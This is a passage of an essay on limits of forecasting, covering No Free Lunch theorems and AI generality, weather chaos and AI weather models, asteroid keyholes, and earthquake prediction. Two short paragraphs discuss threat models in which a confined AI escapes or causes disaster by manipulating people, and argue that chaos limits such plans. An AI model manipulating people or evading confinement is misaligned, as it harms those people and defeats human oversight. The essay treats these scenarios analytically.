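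Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They do not conclude that AI will stay weak, and the system they propose would be close to a superintelligence even if it consisted of many specialized parts.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses formal definitions to reach a related conclusion, that whether a system is general depends on which tasks it faces and how often. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in that mix can stop a system from counting as general. Much of this sensitivity comes from using a threshold. If "general" means succeeding on 95 percent of tasks, a system that just reaches 95 percent no longer qualifies when slightly more of its tasks are ones it fails, even though its average success rate hardly changes. The result is more worrying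 if failing the few added tasks would be catastrophic.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that an intelligence explosion was possible, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in our universe, where a coin that has landed heads a million times is likely to land heads again. Someone who considered every sequence of flips equally likely would still put the chance of tails on the next flip at one half.

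Yudkowsky compares several ways to predict a coin. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is perfect for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails this is about two-thirds. Within a few hundred flips the rule does nearly as well as the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. It misses the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of the scale. It is an ideal method that includes every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No real computer can carry it out, but it would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can produce.

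Each method is more general than the one before, in that it works in more of the worlds that have patterns. The theorem still holds because each method does worse in other worlds, but the loss can be small. One can measure it by counting the bits needed to record the flips using the predictions. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, Laplace's rule needs on average about 4 bits more than the 1,000 that pure guessing needs. For a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, it needs about 154 fewer.

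As an example of human generality, Yudkowsky notes that people could walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the laws of physics are the same there as on Earth. He grants that people would fail in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future. This concedes Chollet's point that intelligence is relative to a class of problems, but the class may be so broad that the concession barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Chollet would need evidence that the problems a superintelligence faces have too little in common, and the theorem does not provide it.

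### One learner for many kinds of data

Yudkowsky mostly assumes that the world has simple patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests this assumption on real datasets, and also tests whether neural networks favor simple patterns.

They first used trained networks to compress labels, such as the names of the objects in a collection of pictures. If a network predicts the labels better than chance, one can store a compressed copy of the network and a list of corrections instead of the labels. This saved a great deal of space for most of the tables they tried and for two standard image collections. Labels drawn uniformly at random almost never allow such savings, so the team could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that these labels were drawn that way.

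Next they gave networks designed for images a task unrelated to images. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. Neighboring pixels had no special relationship, so the networks' built-in assumptions about pictures were wrong, but the networks still predicted well. The team also calculated an upper limit on the networks' error from their compressed size and their performance in training, and this limit was close to the measured error. A preference for simple solutions therefore explained most of the success.

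Language models showed the same bias toward simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, for example 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i) \times i$, and measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin flips would.

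A single learner can also adapt to the amount of data. The team combined a small image network, which does well on small datasets, with a large one, which does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination performed well on both. They also calculated that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and kept the best, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that its error rates on the test and on new examples would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points.

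Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models. Their experiments are strong evidence against the claim that each subject needs its own kind of learner. They are weaker evidence about which subjects a learner can master, because people collect datasets when they expect to find a pattern. The calculation about 100 million models requires new examples from the same source as the test examples, which a forecaster of rare disasters may not have.

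Low Kolmogorov complexity is not enough for learning either, because it does not measure how long it takes to find or run the program. Rule 30's middle column and the output of cryptographic pseudorandom generators both look random, even though short programs produce them.

### Events without precedent

Wolpert does not believe that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that the uniform average is a tool for finding out what a method assumes. Showing that real-world problems are not equally likely does not show which algorithm suits them. He answers an earlier argument from Kolmogorov complexity by pointing out that it assumes short programs are more likely, an assumption consistent with his theorems.

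Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist sets some of the data aside, tests each method on them, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. A scientist who used "anti-cross-validation" would keep the one with the most errors. Averaged over all possible functions, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he notes that nobody has formally stated the assumption that makes cross-validation better. Two universes could agree on every experiment so far and differ on the next, and we could not tell from any amount of past data which one we live in.

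This is David Hume's problem of induction, and it applies to predictions about bridges and sunrises as much as to AI. It gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would forecast worse than people do. A skeptic who trusts an engineer's calculation already accepts that the world is regular enough to learn from. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar point, that an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments, but raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might show that even this is very hard. Such a theorem would have to address the environments that actually occur.

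The theorems still rule out a learner that succeeds without assumptions. Every forecast depends on an assumption about how unseen cases resemble seen ones, and greater intelligence does not remove this dependence. Forecasters can check the assumption against a long record for familiar events, such as ordinary river floods, but not for a kind of event that has never happened. In that case, a method with an excellent record may fail without warning, as an AI weather model can outside the range of its training data.

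In the early 1980s, atmospheric chemists expected industrial gases to thin the ozone layer slowly. Their models covered reactions between gases, which they had studied in detail. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice particles in polar clouds. A superintelligence might well have thought of those reactions, since chemists already knew that surfaces can speed up reactions elsewhere. New events often have familiar parts, and a reasoner who knows those parts well can foresee some of the events. But the superintelligence would have needed measurements to find out how fast the reactions ran in real clouds.

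Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that does not average over tasks. In this version, for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner will do perfectly. As with worst-case inputs, this matters mainly when an opponent chooses the task.

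## Weather: how small errors limit forecasts

Weather forecasts for a particular day become useless beyond about ten days ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecasters face this limit even though they have known the main equations for moving air since the nineteenth century and learn every day how good their last forecasts were. They also have a long record to learn from, which forecasters of unprecedented events lack.

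Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size $\delta$, and errors grow exponentially at a rate $\lambda$. After a time $t$ the error is $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, it lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

If the error in a storm's position doubles every day, $\lambda$ is about 0.69 per day. Forecasters who know the position to within 10 kilometers and can tolerate an error of 320 kilometers can forecast it five days ahead. If they measured the position a thousand times better, to within 10 meters, they would gain $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement, to within a centimeter, would add only about ten more. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Computing speed does not appear in the formula, although a faster computer may reduce the initial error $\delta$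 by making better use of satellite data.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out an example for an idealized pinball table. Three round disks of radius $R$ = 2 centimeters stand in a triangle, with gaps of $L$ = 5 centimeters between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If they strike at an angle $\theta$ from head-on, these directions differ by $d/(R\cos\theta)$. The bounce doubles the difference, so by the time the balls have traveled the distance $L$ to the next disk, they are at least this far apart:

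$$\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,d \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d.$$

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five. If the balls start $10^{-10}$ meters apart, about the width of an atom, they are 2.4 centimeters apart after 12 bounces. One can then hit the center of a disk that the other misses completely. A launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimeter would allow predictions for fewer than five bounces, and a launcher a thousand times more accurate would allow them for about nine.

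The uncertainty principle would let a player measure the position of a steel ball of about 80 grams to about $10^{-17}$ meters without making its speed too uncertain. That is ten million times finer than an atom's width, which Heninger treats as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows. But the extra precision raises the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22, and atom-sized bumps on the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner.

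### Lorenz's stronger claim

The horizon formula is based on the assumption that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In that case, better measurements always extend the forecast, though slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements help less in the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A thundercloud can change completely within an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometers wide takes days. An error about a cloud therefore grows very fast, then causes errors in somewhat larger features, and so on up to the largest. Specialists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this process.

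How fast errors spread to larger features depends on how the wind's energy is distributed across features of different sizes. Smaller features have a larger wavenumber $k$. If the energy falls off as $k^{-p}$, the time an error needs to spread to features twice as large is roughly proportional to $k^{-(3-p)/2}$. In the atmosphere, $p$ is about 3 for features larger than about 400 kilometers and about 5/3 for smaller ones. When $p$ = 5/3, halving a feature's size multiplies this time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63.

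Suppose an error takes 24 hours to spread from features 400 kilometers wide to features 800 kilometers wide. It then needs about 15 hours to get from 200 to 400 kilometers, and 9.5 hours from 100 to 200. Even an error that starts out infinitely small reaches the 800-kilometer features within

$$24\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{24}{1-0.63} \approx 65 \text{ hours}.$$

Measuring every feature at least 100 kilometers wide would give forecasters 49 of these hours. Measuring all smaller motions too, down to an insect's wingbeat, would add at most 16 more. If $p$ were 3 or more at every size, the steps would not get shorter, so the sum would have no limit.

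In weather simulations, tiny initial errors grow quickly. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran a physics-based German model on a grid fine enough to show individual storm clouds. They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. Within 12 hours, the variance of the winds between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold. Because variance is the square of the typical difference, the differences grew about 300-fold, which erased most of the benefit of starting with errors a thousand times smaller than today's. After two days, the growth had slowed to about one doubling a day.

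Selz and an earlier team estimated that this fast growth of small errors dominates only when the starting errors are about a tenth the size of today's. The butterfly effect therefore has little influence on present forecasts, which start with errors large enough to distort the prediction of whole storm systems directly. It would matter much more to a superintelligence with far better instruments.

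### About two weeks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated how much further ahead forecasters could learn to predict the weather. They used the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs for its daily forecasts, and started groups of ten forecasts on six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real measurements in one set of forecasts, and by a tenth as much in another. Assuming the model was perfect, they measured how long the forecasts took to become as different from each other as randomly chosen weather for the season.

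Forecasts for the middle latitudes, where most people live, are currently useful for about ten days, up from seven about 30 years ago. Cutting errors in the starting state tenfold would extend this by as much as five days, but the gain for thunderstorms would be much smaller. Small differences in the starting state can produce very different forecasts. In January 2016, northern Europe was unusually cold, while temperatures in most of the United States were near normal. A forecast made 15 days earlier missed the European cold. Another, from an almost identical starting state, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

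In similar experiments, Falko Judt and others found that errors stopped growing only after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures come from models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state. A single tenfold reduction isn't enough to tell whether the next would help as much, which is where Lorenz's claim differs from the simple formula. The thousandfold reduction is better evidence of this, but it depends on how well the German model represents clouds.

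### AI models without butterflies

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They now beat physics-based models on many measures in forecasts for up to ten days or more ahead, and run thousands of times faster. If they could also forecast usefully beyond two weeks, the two-week limit might be due to flaws in the older models.

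In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) added tiny errors to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model. The errors did not grow rapidly at first, as they do in physics-based models. Taken at face value, this would mean that good enough measurements could make the weather predictable indefinitely. But when the starting errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, Pangu-Weather behaved much like the physics-based models.

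In the 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but the differences did not follow the rain, as they did in the German model. In two of the AI models the fast growth was numerical noise, because it disappeared when the computer used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger features over five days, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast growth of the smallest errors poorly.

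Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on simplified equations in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. When a network was trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. A network trained on the complete data showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but it predicted the slow variables much less accurately.

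Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four versions advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Error growth resembled the butterfly effect more closely in the one-hour version than in the 24-hour version, but the useful forecast was shorter, at 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of this decline may be due to the one-hour version's own mistakes, which accumulate because it has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast.

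Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to infer past weather from present weather. Its estimates stayed skillful up to 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models fail almost immediately when run backward, because friction and mixing erase differences, and reversing those processes rapidly magnifies every small error. The AI models evidently describe a smoother atmosphere than the real one. This helps them forecast large weather patterns, since they include the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions would create. But it makes them poor evidence of how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

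Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, found the same smoothing in year-long runs. The models that remained stable removed noise the team had added to their inputs. Two forecasts from such a model that start from nearly identical conditions may stay close together for a while, even if the real atmosphere would quickly diverge from those same starting points.

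### Forecasts that match the weather for a month

A longer horizon would be more convincing if the forecasts matched real weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced such forecasts with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They ran it from an estimate of the atmosphere's state and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and repeated this many times while lengthening the forecast.

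For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the squared forecast error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases where the adjustments were optimized over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather of the following weeks.

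Vonich and Hakim argued that such starting states should not exist if small errors inevitably ruin a forecast within two weeks. Large weather patterns may therefore depend less on small motions than Lorenz thought. They noted that his 1969 model lacked processes that matter in the real atmosphere, including the one that drives midlatitude storms. They also checked whether GraphCast's errors had shrunk only because its forecasts were blurred, and found that for most quantities the forecasts varied about as much as real weather.

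The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, which would be a more serious problem. When the researchers started another weather model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted states, its four-day forecast error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap.

A second study by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens the suspicion. This time they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one percent of the model's size, also reduced the ten-day error by 86 percent. A close match with the known weather therefore doesn't show that the starting state has become more accurate.

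They then adjusted both together, but changed the starting state only when this also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31 percent, compared with 79 percent without this condition. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 percent. Much of the original gain had evidently depended on GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that their month-long forecasts indicate a longer intrinsic limit. To establish a longer limit, somebody would have to find such a starting state from the measurements available on the day and then correctly predict the next month's weather.

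### What the horizon means for a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, because good plans depend on predictions. AI Impacts applies this to stories in which a confined AI causes a disaster by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a long chain of events that only the AI foresaw. Some link in the chain would depend on a chaotic process, so no reasoner could plan the whole chain. This seems right, and it applies equally to a benevolent AI whose plan to prevent a war depended on a long chain of exact events.

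How much a superintelligence could improve forecasts depends on how much regularity people have not yet discovered. In most subjects nobody knows how much remains, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that midlatitude weather forecasts could reach about five days further ahead. If they are right, a superintelligence could warn of a particular winter storm perhaps 15 days ahead, but not two months ahead.

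Whether a forecast gives enough warning depends on how long the protective measures take. Evacuating a coastal city takes a few days, well within the present forecast horizon. A sea wall takes years to build, but its engineers need only the probability of floods of various heights, not their dates. The limit is most harmful for measures that take several weeks and cost too much to keep in place permanently, such as emptying a reservoir to make room for floodwater. A capable adviser would look for plans that avoid such measures, but a poor country may not be able to afford the alternatives.

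Forecasters can also choose to predict less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained an AI model to forecast only the slowly changing components of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. Its forecasts were about as skillful as ECMWF's physics-based ones, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. A farmer can use a forecast that next month will probably be drier than normal, even without knowing which days will be dry.

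Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they warn that in some systems the statistics also change chaotically. If the frequency of severe storms changed unpredictably, even the right height for the sea wall would be uncertain.

AI Impacts extends the argument to people. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, and small differences can become large in less than a second, so an exact copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. This could make it harder for a machine to manipulate someone by simulating their reactions. But nobody has shown that this chaos affects most of what people do. Advertisers and swindlers influence people without predicting individual neurons, and a superintelligence could use the same methods.

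### Steering instead of predicting

The sensitivity that limits forecasts also lets small pushes have large effects. If differences double every day, a push that moves a storm by one kilometer today moves it by about 1,000 kilometers in ten days. But an unnoticed error of one kilometer in the storm's position grows just as much, so a planner can't tell where the storm will end up with or without the push. A single push is therefore useful only within the forecast horizon.

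Repeated pushes can work for much longer. Suppose a controller measures the storm's position every day to within one kilometer and pushes it back toward the intended path. An error of up to one kilometer remains and doubles by the next day, when the controller corrects it again. The storm never strays more than two kilometers from that path, although nobody could have predicted its position a month ahead. If the controller stops for ten days, the error can again grow to about 1,000 kilometers.

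In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method of this kind that makes small, repeated adjustments to keep a chaotic system close to a regular cycle. Experimenters soon used it to control a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field. NASA engineers had already used the sensitivity of orbits near the Earth and Moon to send an old space probe past a comet in 1985 with very little fuel.

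The atmosphere is much harder to control than a metal ribbon, which is easy to measure and push. It has vastly more ways to become unstable, and controlling it would require sensors and equipment over much of the world. A large hurricane releases heat at about $6\times10^{14}$ watts, dozens of times the capacity of all the world's power stations, so nobody could simply overpower one. The hope is to find a small change at the right place and time. In the early 2000s, Ross Hoffman and colleagues found changes in temperature and wind that steered a simulated Hurricane Iniki away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. They had no practical way to make such changes in the real atmosphere.

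Fast AI models could compare many more small interventions in the weather than physics-based models could. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, studied how small changes to the starting state affect Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Super Typhoon Khanun, which took a zigzag path in 2023, and discusses the implications for intervening in tropical cyclones. But a model that misrepresents how small errors grow may also misjudge the effects of small interventions. A superintelligence would need to test any promising intervention in a more accurate model before trying it on a real storm.

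Past attempts also show how hard it is to tell whether an intervention has worked. In October 1947 American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane off the east coast, and it then turned and struck Georgia. Many people blamed the experiment, although later evidence suggested that the storm had already begun to turn. Between 1962 and 1983 the US government's Project Stormfury seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken their winds. The winds fell several times, but researchers later found that untreated hurricanes often weaken in the same way. To know what an intervention had achieved, the operators would need an accurate forecast of what the storm would have done without it.

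## Asteroids, earthquakes and eruptions: how far ahead each can be foreseen

Errors in the forecast of an asteroid's path also grow exponentially, but they take years to double instead of about a day. Astronomers can therefore often say decades in advance that a particular asteroid will miss the Earth. Nobody can make similar forecasts for earthquakes, and volcanologists usually get between a few hours and a few months of warning. Chaos explains only part of the difference, because much depends on whether anyone has seen the asteroid or can measure the rock where an earthquake or eruption begins.

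### How the odds moved for asteroid 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed the Earth two days earlier. It is about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city, and some of the orbits that fitted the observations led to an impact on December 22, 2032. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, put the average time between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years. The estimates changed as astronomers kept observing, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives most of the early ones:

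| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | 1% | |
| February 18, 2025 | 3.1% | |
| February 19, 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| February 20, 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | practically 0 | 4% |
| March 2026 | 0 | 0 |

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes a rise followed by a sudden fall as the usual pattern. The figures for the Moon show why. Imagine a line through the places where the asteroid might pass in December 2032. An impact requires it to cross a stretch of width $w$, and the predicted crossing point lies a distance $d$ from the middle of that stretch, with a typical error (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. If $w$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the probability of an impact is about

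$$P \approx \frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

In 2025 $w$ was 2,630 kilometers, $d$ about 9,800 and $\sigma$ 23,000, which gives 4 percent. If new data had reduced $\sigma$ to 10,000 kilometers without moving the predicted point, the probability would have risen to 6.5 percent. But in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the new images reduced $\sigma$ to 720 kilometers. This put the predicted point almost 30 standard deviations from the Moon, which ruled out an impact.

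The main obstacle was a lack of observations, since the equations were already good enough. De Wit and colleagues also calculated that an asteroid only 10 meters wide on the same orbit would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1 percent. Without Webb, astronomers could not have ruled out that impact.

### Keyholes

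Apophis, an asteroid about 325 meters wide, caused similar alarm in December 2004, when the estimated chance of an impact in April 2029 reached 2.7 percent. Astronomers then found it in images from the previous March, which ruled out the impact. But it will pass only about 39,000 kilometers from the Earth's center, and the Earth's gravity will bend its path by an amount that depends on exactly where it passes.

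A keyhole is a small region near the Earth that an asteroid must pass through on one visit in order to hit the Earth on a later one. If Apophis passed through one keyhole in 2029, for example, it would circle the Sun exactly six times in the next seven years and hit the Earth in 2036. Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis*, calculated that this keyhole was 616 meters wide and that another, which led to an impact in 2068, was only 2.25 meters wide. Paths 2.25 meters apart in 2029 would therefore be roughly one Earth diameter apart by 2068, a magnification of about five million.

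The smaller keyhole was still the greater danger because it lay much closer to the predicted path. Its impact probability was about 2 in a million, compared with 7 in a billion for the larger one. Both figures depended on the asteroid's physical properties. An asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat unevenly, which pushes it slightly. This is called the Yarkovsky effect. Because the tilt of Apophis's axis was unknown, nobody knew whether the push was moving it toward the Sun or away from it. A moderate push would shift its position in 2029 by 138 kilometers. When Farnocchia and colleagues used an older estimate of the asteroid's size, the probability of the 2036 impact increased more than 400-fold.

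Radar and telescope observations reduced the uncertainty in Apophis's 2029 path from hundreds of kilometers to a few, according to ESA's *Apophis impact ruled out for the first time*. These measurements ruled out an impact with Earth for at least a century, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Analysis* (2021).

Astronomers risk ruling out an impact too early. For another asteroid, 2009 FD, new data and a model that included only gravity seemed to rule out the most likely impact, in 2185. Spoto, Milani and colleagues, who describe the case in *Nongravitational perturbations and virtual impactors* (2014), held back this result to avoid a false all-clear, because they knew the model left out the Yarkovsky effect. Including the effect made the range of possible positions in 2185 about ten times wider and put the chance of an impact at 1 in 369. A faster computer would not have corrected the first result,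 because the error was in the model.

Spoto and colleagues also measured how chaotic the orbit is. Errors grow slowly while the asteroid is far from the Earth and jump at each close encounter. Between 2009 and 2185 they grow by a factor of about 300,000 in total. That corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.7 every 14 years, a period called the Lyapunov time. By the horizon formula, measurements a thousand times better would extend a forecast by about 97 years, compared with about ten days for a storm whose errors double daily. After a very close encounter in 2185, the errors would grow much faster.

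Asteroid forecasts can be extended a long way before chaos limits them. A 2009 analysis could predict the orbit of the asteroid Bennu reliably only up to an encounter in 2080. Five years later, *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu* (2014) concentrated on the encounter of 2135. A spacecraft then orbited Bennu for more than two years, and Universe Today's *OSIRIS-Rex got to Know Bennu Really Well* reports the resulting estimate of a 1 in 1,750 chance of an impact by 2300.

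More computing power would do little to help a superintelligence predict asteroid impacts, because existing computers can already follow a million possible orbits. At almost no cost, it could search old images for asteroids that people overlooked, as happened with Apophis. New telescopes would help most. NASA's NEO Surveyor, which will look for dark asteroids by their heat, is due to launch no earlier than September 2027. Keyholes also make prevention easier, since pushing an asteroid a kilometer to one side before a close encounter can be enough to make it miss the keyhole and prevent an impact decades later.

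### The planets and the comets

The planets' orbits are chaotic too. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives the inner planets a Lyapunov time of about five million years. An error of 15 meters in the Earth's position grows to 150 meters after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometers, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) cites many simulations in which the Lyapunov time is five to seven million years. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) found the same chaos with five different time steps, so the chaos is unlikely to be a numerical artifact.

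The orbits of Ceres and Vesta, the two heaviest bodies in the asteroid belt, are the best evidence in this comparison for an intrinsic horizon at any time scale. The two disturb each other and their neighbors so chaotically that the shape of the Earth's orbit can be calculated accurately over only about 60 million years. The Observatoire de Paris explains that knowing their positions to within 1.5 millimeters would not extend that limit. According to *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024), passing stars shorten it by about 10 percent. The limit doesn't matter for protecting people now, because planners can treat the Earth's orbit as known for the next million years.

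Long-period comets are a more practical problem because astronomers usually discover them on their way in. These comets spend most of their time far beyond Neptune and take centuries or much longer to return. Comet IRAS–Araki–Alcock came within 5 million kilometers of the Earth in May 1983, about two weeks after its discovery. Comet Siding Spring passed Mars in October 2014, 22 months after its discovery, at about a third of the distance between the Earth and the Moon.

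These comets move predictably enough, apart from small pushes from escaping gas. A comet whose orbit just reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun takes about 13 years to get there from Neptune's distance, two and a half from Saturn's and one from Jupiter's. The warning time therefore depends on how far away people can see the comet. In 2021 two astronomers found the giant comet Bernardinelli–Bernstein in images from 2014, when it was almost as far away as Neptune. It will reach its closest point to the Sun in 2031. Most comets are much smaller and fainter, so a superintelligence would need far larger telescopes to spot them as early, and perhaps a spacecraft ready to launch.

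### Is earthquake prediction impossible?

Seismologists know where most large earthquakes will occur and roughly how often, but they cannot predict the date of one. The two sides of a fault stick together while the plates that make up the Earth's crust keep moving, and stress builds until the fault slips. The slip starts in a small area and spreads at about three kilometers per second, so a rupture 200 kilometers long takes about a minute.

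In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Robert Geller and three colleagues argued that prediction is inherently impossible. They cited a century of failed attempts, but their main reason was that any small earthquake may grow into a large one, depending on countless fine details of stress and strength throughout a large volume of rock. On this view, nothing special happens before a large earthquake that would reveal its size.

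Their model was a heap of sand to which someone adds one grain at a time. Most grains cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche across the whole heap. In the usual computer version, a square with four grains passes one to each of its four neighbors. Anyone who knows the number of grains on every square can calculate the next avalanche exactly. The model therefore shows only that prediction requires a great deal of detail. It leaves open whether anyone could obtain that detail for a real fault.

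In 2019, Satoshi Ide found evidence for Geller's view. He compared earthquakes off northeastern Japan and found many pairs, one large and one small, whose first seismic waves were almost identical. If large and small earthquakes begin in the same way, even perfect seismometers cannot distinguish them at the start. But slow movement on the fault might still precede the waves.

Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet looked for such movement in *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* (2023). They collected 3,026 GPS records from the two hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip where the earthquake later started, and measured how far it had moved in that direction. The sum of these movements grew faster and faster until the earthquakes began, but no single earthquake showed the signal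 clearly.

Judith Hubbard and Kyle Bradley soon reanalyzed the data and found that the signal disappeared when they removed errors shared by neighboring GPS stations, such as those from the satellites' orbits. In 2024 Hitoshi Hirose and colleagues examined records from tiltmeters, which are much more sensitive than GPS, for the two hours before Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 and found no accelerating slip. A two-hour warning therefore seems too doubtful to rely on, although slip too weak for these instruments to detect could still occur.

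The best test of dense earthquake monitoring took place in Parkfield, California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there roughly every 22 years, so the US Geological Survey expected another before 1993 and filled the area with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, 11 years late, and the instruments recorded no clear warning in the days before it.

Some large earthquakes have foreshocks. On July 20, 2025, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in eastern Russia, and nine days later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck the same area. But a foreshock looks like any other earthquake until the larger one follows. In California, only about 6 percent of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within three days, so an alarm after every earthquake would be false about 94 percent of the time.

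### Machine learning on laboratory and natural faults

AI can predict laboratory earthquakes. In 2017 Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory squeezed a layer of tiny glass beads between blocks and pushed the blocks so that the layer slipped repeatedly. A machine-learning program could estimate the time until the next slip quite accurately from only a brief recording of the beads' faint sounds. More than 4,500 teams later competed to make such predictions.

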